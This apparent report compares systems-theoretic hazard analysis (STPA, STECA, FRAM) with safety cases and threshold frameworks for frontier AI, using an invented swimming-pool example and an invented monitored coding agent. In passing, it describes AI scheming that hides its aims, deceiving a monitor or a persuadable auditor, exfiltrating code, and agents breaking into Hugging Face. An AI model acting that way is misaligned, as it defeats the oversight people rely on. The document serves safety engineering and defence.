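The replies are strongest for claims already written down. An opponent with the right motive will attack the trial of human reviewers harder than its organisers would. But opponents who begin with the developer's text may never check the file permissions either, and Leveson's objection is strongest here. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) offers a way to combine the two approaches. Engineers first carry out hazard analyses, which aim to show that hazards exist, and only then write an argument that uses the results as evidence. The argument is still for safety, but its writers no longer choose which dangers to discuss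 while trying to show that the system is safe.

### How harm can occur when nothing has failed

People who are told to look for danger still need to know where to look. Engineers have traditionally looked for components that might break, assuming that a system is safe if its parts are reliable. Leveson argues that this assumption works fairly well for simple electromechanical equipment but badly for systems that contain a lot of software. In these systems, parts that all work as intended can still combine to cause an accident.

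Software rarely wears out, and it can follow its specification exactly while doing something dangerous. In Leveson's account, accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements, in which somebody made a wrong assumption about how the system operates or did not foresee a state it could get into. Further testing against the same requirements will not reveal the mistake. Greater reliability can even make a system more dangerous, as when a lock on a fire exit never fails.

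*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this lesson to AI, stating that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI model might answer correctly in 99.9% of tests, but this figure does not show who will act on the wrong answers or whether those people could notice the errors. The paper therefore recommends identifying hazards in the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model.

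Backup components are also of limited help if the parts are working. *Beyond Normal Accidents* discusses Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. The paper calls this too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, meaning spare parts or duplicate safeguards, and engineers can also change how the parts interact.

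Leveson describes safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person, team, organisation or program that directs a process and receives feedback about it. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. She attributes the contamination of milk with the chemical melamine, for example, to inadequate control by the public health system. Her theory also covers broken parts. She describes the space shuttle Challenger as being lost because a rubber seal did not control the release of hot gas.

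To choose the right command, a controller needs some picture of the process it directs, which STPA analysts call its process model. For a person, this is a set of beliefs, and for a program, it consists of stored values and the programmers' assumptions. If the process model differs from the real state of the process, a controller can follow its rules and still give a dangerous command. Such mismatches often occur because feedback is missing, late or wrong.

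### The four stages of STPA

An invented example of a public swimming pool can show how an analyst uses these ideas. A circulation pump sends pool water through a pipe in the plant room and back to the pool. A sensor in the pipe measures chlorine. A small dosing computer reads the sensor and switches a dosing pump on and off. The dosing pump adds chlorine further along the same pipe. An attendant tests the water by hand and can close the pool. The manager sets the opening hours and decides when the circulation pump runs.

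The analyst begins by listing losses and hazards. One loss is that a swimmer is injured or falls ill because of the water. A corresponding hazard is that people are in the pool while its chlorine is outside the safe range. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint the system must satisfy: nobody may be in the pool while the chlorine is outside that range. This stage produces a short list of losses, hazards and constraints, with no causes yet.

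The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system. One set of arrows shows commands and another shows feedback. The manager gives the attendant a testing schedule and receives a log of results. The dosing computer sends commands to the dosing pump and receives readings from the sensor. The diagram may already show that something is missing. Here, no arrow runs from the circulation pump to the dosing computer, so the computer has no information about whether the water is moving.

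The third stage produces a list of unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The analyst asks the same four questions about every command in the diagram. For the command "add chlorine", the answers could be as follows.

| Question | Unsafe control action at the pool |
|---|---|
| Could it be dangerous if the command is missing? | The computer does not add chlorine after a crowded afternoon has used it up |
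| Could it be dangerous if the command is given? | The computer adds chlorine while the water in the pipe is standing still |
| Could it come at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The computer adds chlorine only after people have swum in untreated water for an hour |
| Could it last too long or stop too soon? | The computer goes on adding chlorine after the pool has enough |

The analyst does not yet ask what might cause these commands or whether a safeguard would stop them. Mylius describes this restriction as part of the method, and it is a useful defence against confirmation bias, because a person who can dismiss a danger at once by naming a safeguard may never check whether the safeguard works. The drawback is a long list. Mylius' example, an AI agent working inside an AI company, has at least 24 numbered commands, which means at least 96 questions.

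Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which describe what could cause an unsafe control action or a hazard. Possible causes include broken equipment, faulty software, bad instructions from another controller and a mistaken process model. The analyst also considers correct commands that are not carried out properly.

In one loss scenario at the pool, the manager stops the circulation pump at night to save electricity. The water beside the sensor stands still and its chlorine slowly breaks down, so the reading falls. The programmers assumed that water would always be flowing past the sensor, so the computer takes the low reading to mean that the whole pool needs chlorine and switches on the dosing pump. The new chlorine enters further along the pipe and never reaches the sensor, so the reading stays low and the dosing continues. At half past six, the circulation pump starts again and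 pushes the concentrated chlorine into the pool just as the first swimmers get in, two and a half hours before the attendant's first test.

In this scenario the sensor measures correctly, both pumps run as commanded, and the manager and attendant follow the rules. A safety case could truthfully claim that the sensor is accurate, the pumps are reliable and the staff are well trained, without mentioning the danger. Once the scenario is described, the remedies are fairly obvious. The operators could prevent dosing whenever the circulation pump is off, and the attendant could test the water before opening. An analyst who finds the scenario during design can write these remedies into the requirements, but after that the operators would have to add them as extra safeguards.

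### What other methods look for

Several older methods of hazard analysis are also systematic. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects of each. In fault tree analysis, they choose one unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process point by point and uses guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to imagine how it could depart from what the designers intended.

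In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered all three methods for studying AI agents working inside an AI company. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against the older methods for the reasons in the last column of this table.

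| Method | Where it could suit an AI system | Where it suits an AI system badly |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Equipment with known ways of failing, such as log storage or an emergency stop | Dangers that arise from how working components interact |
| Fault tree analysis | A sharply defined event, such as the theft of a model | Gradual loss of control, which may have no clear triggering event |
| HAZOP | A fixed sequence of steps with a stated purpose, such as approving a release | A system in which a component may work against its designers |

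Fault trees, like FMEA, are weak at finding interactions, because analysts traditionally use them to trace an accident back to failed parts. Carlucci and colleagues set these methods aside because of how they work, without comparing their results with STPA's. At the swimming pool, a HAZOP team might do as well as an STPA analyst. It would apply the word "no" to the flow of water in the pipe, ask what happens when there is no flow, and probably find the night-time dosing. An FMEA team could miss it, because no component fails. A fault tree could include it only if somebody thought of the stopped circulation pump as a possible cause.

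Analysts can also use several methods together. The safety-case pattern in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* takes evidence from FMEA, fault trees and STPA, and the paper points out that fault trees and STPA are similar in their causal reasoning. An AI company could reasonably use FMEA on the equipment that stops an agent and STPA on the people and software that decide when to use that equipment.

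Carlucci and colleagues also considered quantifying the risk by dividing a threat into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the estimates. They say researchers have done this for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, where there is a standard breakdown of how attacks proceed and decades of data. They did not think it would work for loss of control, which has no accepted breakdown into steps and no catastrophic cases to count.

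### STECA and FRAM

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA together with two other methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming described in 2015, is a method for examining a system that exists mainly on paper. The analyst starts from a document that describes who the controllers are, what they are authorised to do and what feedback they should receive. The analyst then asks whether each loop of command and feedback is complete, whether each safety responsibility has an owner, and whether the controllers coordinate.

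The pool's handbook might state that the pool will close if the water is unsafe, without saying who has the authority to close it. An STPA analyst who already knows the pool might assume this is the attendant's job and draw the arrow. An analyst using STECA records that the handbook names nobody. STECA is therefore well suited to finding failed handovers, in which each team believes another is dealing with a risk.

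AI companies do not publish a single document of the kind STECA needs, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a typical developer, using safety frameworks, other company reports and laws. They first modelled the controls in that document and derived requirements from it, recording gaps without trying to fill them. They then compared the requirements with other evidence, such as research on how the controls work and accounts from whistleblowers, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each unknown becomes a specific question for the developer. For example, they found a controller in their sources who could expand the use of a model but none who could reduce it. They stress that a developer may have somebody in this role without saying so in public, but a checker with access to internal documents could find out.

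The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is useful for analysing harm that develops gradually out of ordinary work. Analysts model the main activities in a system and examine how normal variation in one affects the others. On a busy morning, the pool attendant may test the water half an hour late. The manager may check the log only once a week when the pool has been quiet, and a new employee may round the readings to the nearest whole number. Each habit is harmless by itself, but together they could let the chlorine drift for days before anyone noticed.

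An STPA diagram shows how people are supposed to control the system, so it may not include these habits. An analyst could still find some of them by asking about late or missing commands, but FRAM directs attention to them from the start. In an AI company, people who review an agent's code might read a little faster each month as the agent writes more. Carlucci and colleagues conclude from their FRAM analysis that such variation can gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent of one another. The analyst needs to know how people actually work, and an outsider can learn very little about that from a company's published documents.

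### Mylius' argument for checking coverage

In his talk *STPA & AI Control*, Mylius (2025) asked how the people building a safety case can be very confident that it covers everything important. He proposed comparing the safety case with a list of dangers produced by a systematic method, an approach he explains in more detail in his paper on STPA.

The argument depends on the two lists being produced in different ways. People writing a safety case can only include risks they have thought of, whereas an STPA analyst works from a model of the system and has to ask four questions about every command in it, including commands that nobody considers dangerous. The checker can then test the safety case against each resulting loss scenario. If the scenario could happen even though every claim in the safety case was true, the checker has probably found a coverage gap. If the safety case does address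 the scenario, the checker can examine whether the evidence is adequate.

Mylius says that other systematic methods might produce results similar to STPA's, but he prefers STPA for AI because its control structure puts people, organisations and software in one diagram. This helps an analyst find dangers with both a human and a technical cause, such as an agent that persuades a human auditor to approve its work. That danger requires an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel through which the agent can reach them. Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent and identified causes of harm that the sketch had not spelled out, although it was not meant to be exhaustive.

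He also describes how to build a safety case directly from STPA. Its writers would claim that the system prevents each loss, support this with claims about each hazard, and continue down through the commands and loss scenarios to evidence that safeguards are in place. When the system changes, they could then see which claims to revise. But because the safety case is derived from the analysis, comparing the two could reveal copying errors but not dangers that the analysis missed. Finding those would require another analysis.

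A check can also lose its independence, less obviously, if the checker takes the hazards from the developer's own threat model and so takes over its omissions. In his demonstration, Mylius assumed that an existing threat model had supplied 18 hazards, but he did this to illustrate the method and concentrated on one of them. Suppose the threat model for a coding agent mentions stolen company code but not customers' medical records. The checker might then ask all four questions about every command without asking whether the command could expose a patient's records. To avoid this, the checker needs to draw up the losses and hazards before reading the developer's list.

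Leveson would probably regard a coverage check as a poor substitute for earlier work. She writes in her slides that safety must be built in and cannot be added later or through certification. Mylius agrees that early analysis is better, since engineers can use it in design decisions, but he thinks analysing a system already in use is also worthwhile. The two positions are compatible, because a late analysis can find a missing risk even if the company could have dealt with it much more easily a year earlier.

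Mylius recommends a small pilot to find out how much work the method takes. One or two people would analyse a single threat. If they already work in system safety, they would need a few weeks of training first. They would ask the people who know the system best how it operates, and compare their results with the risks the company had already identified. The company would record the hours spent and the severity of any new dangers. He points to a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service.

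### Whether high assurance is impossible without a systematic method

Mylius claims that high certainty is impossible without a systematic method. This goes further than his argument for checking coverage, and later in the paper he says only that checking completeness is "challenging" unless the method is systematic. If the stronger claim is right, a developer that relies on expert workshops can never justify high confidence in its safety case, however good the experts are.

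Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because some systems are so simple that a competent person can see everything important they could do. Nobody needs STPA, for example, to be confident that a pocket calculator poses no unknown catastrophic risk. The claim is much more plausible for an AI agent with access to a company's files, software and staff, because there are far too many possible interactions for anyone to keep in mind.

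Even for such an agent, a workshop might happen to identify every significant risk, but nobody would know that it had. The minutes record the dangers that people raised, and it is hard to tell from them which parts of the system no one discussed. An STPA leaves a diagram and a set of answers, from which another person can see, for example, that the analysts never asked what happens if the command to stop the agent comes late, or that they left out the cloud provider. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different diagrams and hazards, and say that these methods make such judgements open to inspection without removing them. This supports a narrower version of Mylius' claim, that a systematic method makes it possible to check what the analysts considered, which is very hard to do after an unstructured discussion.

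A systematic method is not enough for certainty, either. Leveson says in a talk slide quoted by Surfing Complexity that hazard analysis, by any method, "cannot prove that no problems exist", and she calls it futile to use one to prove that a system is safe. If high assurance means near-certainty that nothing is missing, then Mylius has shown at most that a developer needs a systematic method to reach it, not that STPA would be enough. His claim is also not a reason to choose STPA in particular, since HAZOP, FMEA and fault tree analysis are systematic too.

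The case for a coverage check does not depend on the stronger claim. Mylius cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon, because they would struggle to achieve enough security and to deal with models that scheme against them. Mylius replies that companies that deploy models anyway would understand the risks better if they had a list of loss scenarios.

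## The view that effort should go to a few severe threats

STPA asks four questions about every command, which soon produces a long list, and a developer with a model to release may doubt that its few safety specialists should answer them all. The specialists could instead spend nearly all their effort on a handful of threats that might do enormous damage.

Limited time is one reason to focus on a few severe threats. Six people took three months to review DeepMind's safety case for a single model, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a new report on its models' risks every three to six months. Someone also has to read and rate every entry on a long list of hazards, and a deadly hazard can get the same cursory treatment as a trivial one, as happened with the Nimrod. Mylius expects some AI companies to object that STPA would slow them down and distract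 them from the most significant risks.

### Tripwires and capability thresholds

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes a way to choose the few threats that matter most. A tripwire capability is an ability that would make an AI model dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly costly safeguards. The developer commits in advance to having those safeguards in place if a model has the ability, even if that means delaying the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get that help.

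Karnofsky looks for abilities that might emerge fairly soon, with a plausible account of how they would lead to harm. The harm must have a substantial chance of costing society more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to build, because easy ones need no elaborate commitment. The description of the ability should help people design a "limit eval", the hardest test of it that anyone could run in practice. For the weapons example, a limit eval might check whether the model can take an amateur all the way through a harmless task of equal difficulty.

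His list has six entries. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and cover helping a non-expert make a basic one and helping a moderately resourced state develop advanced ones. Two concern cyberattacks, and cover giving such a state the abilities of the best intelligence services and greatly speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The other two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. The damage condition can exclude threats such as fraud. An AI model might be very useful to fraudsters, but banks would probably respond to the first incidents with better detection before the losses became enormous.

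Karnofsky drew up the list after talking to company teams, government AI safety institutes and specialists, and making rough damage estimates with collaborators. He calls it a sketch, and at the time nobody had published an in-depth analysis of any of the six threats. The list therefore rests on informed judgement, and another group could reasonably choose different threats.

AI companies have chosen different threats to focus on. Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and one for the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks by users, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cybersecurity as one of its three areas. A company can define such a threshold quite precisely. Anthropic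 would consider its research threshold crossed if, for instance, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" to spot less extreme risks sooner.

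A threshold can direct effort quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI said this made strengthening its monitoring and containment throughout training more urgent. But its agents had also just broken into Hugging Face, so the threshold may not have been the only reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that sets the threshold because it was out of date.

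### Greenblatt's doubts about high assurance

Ryan Greenblatt's January 2025 argument gives another reason to concentrate on the worst threats. He defines a high-assurance safety case as a structured, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests that the total risk over the company's lifetime might have to be below 0.25%. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, he gives it less than a 20% chance of producing such a case.

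One obstacle is theft. The company would have to protect its model against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt thinks no AI company is likely to manage this in four years. The other is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, Greenblatt might still put the probability of scheming at about 3%. The company would then need another argument strong enough to cut the risk more than tenfold. He also doubts that a company would stop if it failed, because the pause might have to last many years and the company would lose its place at the frontier.

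Greenblatt's argument, though not about hazard analysis, affects how much a coverage check is worth. If a company is going to release its model anyway, finding a gap in its safety case helps only if somebody acts on it. Greenblatt would rather researchers produce clear evidence of danger or find out which safety techniques work best. By that standard, a checker who finds fifteen moderate gaps may do less good than one who demonstrates one severe danger.

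Anthropic has since moved in the direction Greenblatt predicted. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. If it clearly leads its competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay development until it has a strong argument for safety. Its risk reports estimate the remaining danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. They are close to the risk analysis that Greenblatt considered more useful than a safety case when development will continue regardless.

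Other changes are less favourable to his view. When he wrote, DeepMind's framework did not yet commit the company to any safeguards, but it now requires safety case reviews. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it interrupted training in both August and September 2026. Those interruptions lasted days or weeks and followed security incidents, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for years because it could not prove its AI safe.

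Greenblatt makes a related criticism, that developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good reply to someone who thinks of a safety case as a document written just before release, but it does not make model theft any easier to prevent.

### Ranking threats with numbers

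Quantitative risk modelling offers a more explicit way to choose between threats. The analyst divides a threat into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × loss per success

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the steps. The figures below are invented and compare two ways criminals or hostile states might misuse an AI model.

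| | Ransom attack on a hospital | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 4 |
| The attacker gets useful help from the model | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The attacker gets into the network | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Nobody notices in time | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| The attack does the intended damage | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.4 | 0.002 |
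| Loss per success | $50 million | $50 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $100 million |

A hospital attack would succeed about once every two and a half years and a grid attack once every 500 years, but the grid attack ranks higher because its expected loss is five times as large. The analyst can also use the steps to see where a safeguard would help, since halving the chance that attackers get useful help from the model would halve the expected loss. To estimate how much of that loss comes from AI, the analyst would repeat the calculation for attackers without the model and subtract the result.

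The ranking depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of getting into the grid's network were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the two threats would have the same expected loss. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction on each of five steps will get a result that is wrong by a factor of 243.

This method suits cyber misuse better than loss of control because, as Carlucci and colleagues pointed out, loss of control has no standard breakdown into steps and no past catastrophes to count. Analysts can also check their damage figures for cyberattacks against real events, such as the 2017 NotPetya attack, which Karnofsky says cost an estimated $10 billion. Some cyber harms are still hard to price. Karnofsky could not say how to put a dollar figure on the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which did its worst damage to American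 covert operations in China.

The steps towards loss of control may also depend on one another in ways that are hard to estimate. A scheming model might use the same deception to get past both an automated monitor and a human reviewer, so an analyst who treated the two safeguards as independent would underestimate the risk. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe, because quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events.

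Human extinction poses a further difficulty because, as Feakins and colleagues observe, its severity would seem to be infinite. Even a negligible probability of extinction would then outweigh every other threat, and the calculation could no longer be used to rank threats. They suggest borrowing the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

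Quantitative modelling also needs a list of threats to start from. The table has columns for hospitals and the power grid because somebody thought of them, and it leaves out any threat that nobody has thought of.

### Severe harm from ordinary causes

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but harm also depends on where people use it and who is in charge. The hypothetical coding agent could expose customers' medical records without any dangerous capability, because it had access to the wrong files. Outside reviewers of DeepMind's framework found that it omits ordinary mistakes and combinations of misuse and misalignment.

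Ordinary causes can lead to severe harm as well as to losses such as leaked records, which a supporter of prioritising could call minor compared with a pandemic. In one of Mylius' loss scenarios, staff detect an AI agent trying to smuggle out sensitive code, but they delay shutting it down because the company wants to finish important research. The security team lacks the authority to insist. A test of the model's abilities would not reveal this lack of authority, which could also delay the response to a far worse emergency.

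Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about company culture. They criticise a paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think that the more capable a system is, the more it is likely to need a safe organisation around it. They offer no data, but it seems unlikely that an organisation's ability to shut a system down would matter less as the system became more dangerous.

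Karnofsky's criteria are also compatible with a wider search. His tripwires exclude risks that are easy to remedy, because developers can apply the remedies as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible. Correcting an agent's file permissions is one such remedy. But the developer has to know about the risk first, and a list of tripwires will not help identify it.

Companies may also favour threats that are easy to measure. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares documents that four AI companies published between 2023 and 2026. It identifies four filters that a risk usually has to pass to stay in a company's framework: whether it can be measured, how severe it is, whether it can be audited, and how much addressing it would weaken the company's competitive position. The paper is a preprint that Maynard rewrote from a draft by Anthropic's model Fable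 5, so his interpretation needs some caution, but readers can check the published documents themselves.

Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI tracked it as one of four risk categories in December 2023, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the framework and said it would address persuasion through rules for its models, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, so a severity-based framework can include it.

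### Which harms count as hazards

A company that wants to concentrate on severe threats has to define "severe", and definitions differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

| Source of the definition | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | More than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |
| Clymer and colleagues, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars |
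| Karnofsky | No figure | More than $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on how likely it is |
| OpenAI, as quoted by Maynard | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

DeepMind's reviewers would count CrowdStrike's faulty update as severe, since it caused an estimated $2 billion or more in British losses. Those losses would fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, as would the estimated cost of NotPetya. Because of such different definitions, two checkers could compare the same hazard analysis with the same safety case and disagree about whether the safety case had a significant gap.

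Feakins and colleagues question whether the scale of damage should decide what counts as a hazard. Safety engineers normally include physical and environmental harm, and increasingly some psychological harm. A chatbot that flatters its users and agrees with whatever they say could reinforce prejudice or harm their mental health without causing a catastrophe. They also ask whether training a model towards a badly specified goal, which engineers already recognise as a hazard, should count as one only if the model could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only if it is superintelligent and scheming. They do not settle the question, but they ask who should, especially if a regulator will evaluate safety cases.

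Engineers outside AI also use levels to decide how much protection a system needs. Feakins and colleagues compare AI companies' thresholds with safety integrity levels, which specify how much a safety function must reduce a risk. Engineers set those levels after assessing the risk, usually under an industry standard, whereas AI developers have set theirs under voluntary commitments. The comparison suggests that thresholds are reasonable if someone has first searched for the hazards they should cover.

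### Legal duties and companies' own lists

According to Maynard, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI and most of its main rivals have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models as a way of meeting those obligations.

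These laws have affected what companies write down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under the Californian law and "systemic" risks under the European one. Anthropic focuses its policy on the risks it prioritises most and uses separate documents for legal requirements that go further. Anyone checking whether one of these companies has overlooked a risk therefore needs to read its compliance documents as well as its voluntary framework.

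A duty to publish a framework on catastrophic risk does not ensure that anyone has searched for hazards systematically. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU code, that has a step for identifying risks before a separate step for sorting them into tiers. A company could use STPA to identify the risks, but it could also just hold a short workshop. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the rules and does not believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

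Company practice may be moving in this direction. Flynn and colleagues say Google DeepMind's assessments now include "systematic risk identification", and the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists risk identification as the first part of its risk management process. Flynn and colleagues do not name a method, so their announcement does not show whether DeepMind's approach resembles STPA.

### Limiting STPA to chosen losses

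Mylius accepts much of the argument for setting priorities. If a company already knows of hazards that particularly concern it, he thinks safety work should focus on preventing those rather than attempt full coverage. STPA allows this focus because the analyst records which hazards each unsafe command could lead to and which losses each hazard could cause.

If the company's managers care most about theft of the model, the analyst still has to draw the whole control structure, with every command and feedback channel. The analyst saves effort at the third stage by asking whether each command could become unsafe in a way that might lead to the theft, and then works out loss scenarios only for the commands that could. A late order to disconnect the network would stay in the analysis, while a late request for an ordinary progress report would probably be dropped.

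This addresses the complaint about long lists better than the complaint about time, because drawing the control structure may be a large part of the work. Mylius expects companies to reuse much of that structure for other threats and products, so the first analysis should take the most time, but he does not measure how much time this saves.

A limited STPA also keeps an important advantage over a list of dangerous abilities, because the analyst starts from a severe loss and has to consider tired reviewers, unclear authority and missing feedback as possible causes. The analysis still depends on the company choosing the right losses.

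## How to compare a hazard analysis with a finished safety case

Once a company has chosen the losses it cares about, someone can list the ways those losses might happen and look for each one in the safety case. Mylius suggests using loss scenarios to test a safety case's coverage, but he does not explain how to make the comparison. The procedure below takes some of its steps from his paper and from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The other steps are a synthesis and are marked as such in the table.

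### The steps of a coverage check

| Step | What the checker does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the version of the safety case | Synthesis |
| 2 | Model the system without using the case's own list of hazards | Mylius for the model, DeepMind's outside reviewers for analysing first and comparing afterwards |
| 3 | Derive loss scenarios | Mylius, following the STPA handbook |
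| 4 | Match each loss scenario to claims and evidence | Mylius for the idea, synthesis for the details |
| 5 | Match each claim back to a loss scenario | Synthesis |
| 6 | Sort the mismatches into the four kinds of gap | Synthesis |
| 7 | Judge how significant each mismatch is | Mylius for the step, DeepMind's outside reviewers for the criteria |
| 8 | Have the company revise the safety case or the system | Mylius |
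| 9 | Repeat the check after changes | Mylius and chemical safety rules |

A safety case can change while people are examining it, so the checker first records its date and the model, software and permissions it covers. Otherwise the company could answer a finding with text it added after the check began, and nobody would know whether the earlier version had a gap. The checker also lists any other safety cases that this one relies on to address a risk.

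The checker then sets the safety case aside and draws the control structure from system diagrams, permission settings and interviews with the people who run the system. If the only good description of the system is in the safety case, a colleague can copy it out without the hazards and claims. DeepMind's outside reviewers recommend a similar order, in which reviewers first work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare the result with the developer's analysis and assess what any differences mean for the case.

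The later stages of STPA turn the control structure into a list of loss scenarios. The checker should finish and date this list before reading the case's claims, so that they don't drop a scenario because of a reassuring claim.

To match a scenario to the safety case, the checker looks for a claim that must be false if the scenario happens, and then for evidence that the claim is true. Similar wording is not enough. In one of Mylius' loss scenarios, software instructs an AI agent to clear its memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory in place and nobody checks. A company might claim that its agent starts every task with an empty memory, and cite a log of the instructions. The log is evidence only that the software sent the instructions, so the checker still needs evidence that the memory was empty afterwards.

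In the reverse match, the checker takes each claim and looks for a loss scenario that it helps to prevent. If there isn't one, the claim may be unnecessary, and the company can stop spending money on evidence for it. But the people who wrote it may also have known about a danger that the hazard analysis missed. Suppose a company claims that its agent's computers never use more than a certain amount of electricity, but no loss scenario involves electricity. The checker asks why the claim is there, and an engineer explains that an overload last spring cut the power to the computer that monitors the agent, so the agent worked unmonitored for an afternoon. The checker adds this scenario to the hazard analysis.

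The checker sorts the mismatches by kind because each kind needs a different repair. If a claim lacks evidence, somebody may only have to run a better test. If an assumption is false, the company has to correct the assumption or change the system to make it true. If a handover failed, a named team has to accept the risk. If a risk is absent from the case, the company has to assess it from scratch. Some mismatches are of two kinds, and the checker should record both, because repairing one would leave the other.

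A mismatch is a coverage gap only if the risk is significant. The outside reviewers judged how critical DeepMind's system was using three factors familiar from car making: the severity of the harm, the amount of exposure to the danger, and how far anyone could control it. The checker can use the same factors to assess each loss scenario. Because definitions of severe harm differ widely, the company and the checker should agree on a threshold before they see the mismatches.

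The checker should also record each dismissed scenario and the reason for dismissing it. Carlucci and colleagues did this for two dangers they dropped from their analysis. Ordinary safeguards made one unrealistic, and the other was a matter of normal software quality.

The company can then change the system, collect better evidence or narrow the top claim. Findings can easily go unanswered at this stage, as the Nimrod's open hazards did. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), a US federal regulation that covers chemical plants, requires employers to resolve the findings of a hazard analysis in good time, write a schedule for the work, and keep a record of each resolution for as long as the process is in use.

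### An invented example: an agent that staff stop too late

The company in this invented example lets its coding agent change settings on live systems without waiting for a human reviewer. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the agent's work and sends an alert when it finds a dangerous change. The top claim is that the agent is safe enough for the company's engineers to use for six months. It rests on two sub-claims, that the monitor detects dangerous changes and that staff can stop the agent. Suppose both are true. The monitor flagged every dangerous change in a long trial, and staff stopped the agent within a minute in every drill.

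| Event | Minutes after the agent makes a harmful change |
|---|---|
| The change takes effect | 10 |
| The alert reaches staff | 30 |
| Staff finish triage, in which they decide whether the alert is real | 45 |
| The agent stops | 46 |

The agent stops 36 minutes after the change has taken effect. The top claim is therefore false, although both sub-claims are true. Stopping the agent doesn't undo the change, so the harm continues until someone reverses the change.

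According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a 30-minute delay before review, as in the example. The STPA by Carlucci and colleagues of a typical AI developer also includes almost the same unsafe control action as the example, in which safety staff shut down an AI agent after it has produced harmful output. They list several possible causes, including a slow decision procedure and a late signal.

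Argument review and STPA would lead to different questions about the invented case.

| Part of the safety case | What an argument reviewer would ask | What an STPA analyst would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects dangerous changes | Were the changes in the trial like the ones the agent would make? | What happens if an alert is missing, wrong or late? |
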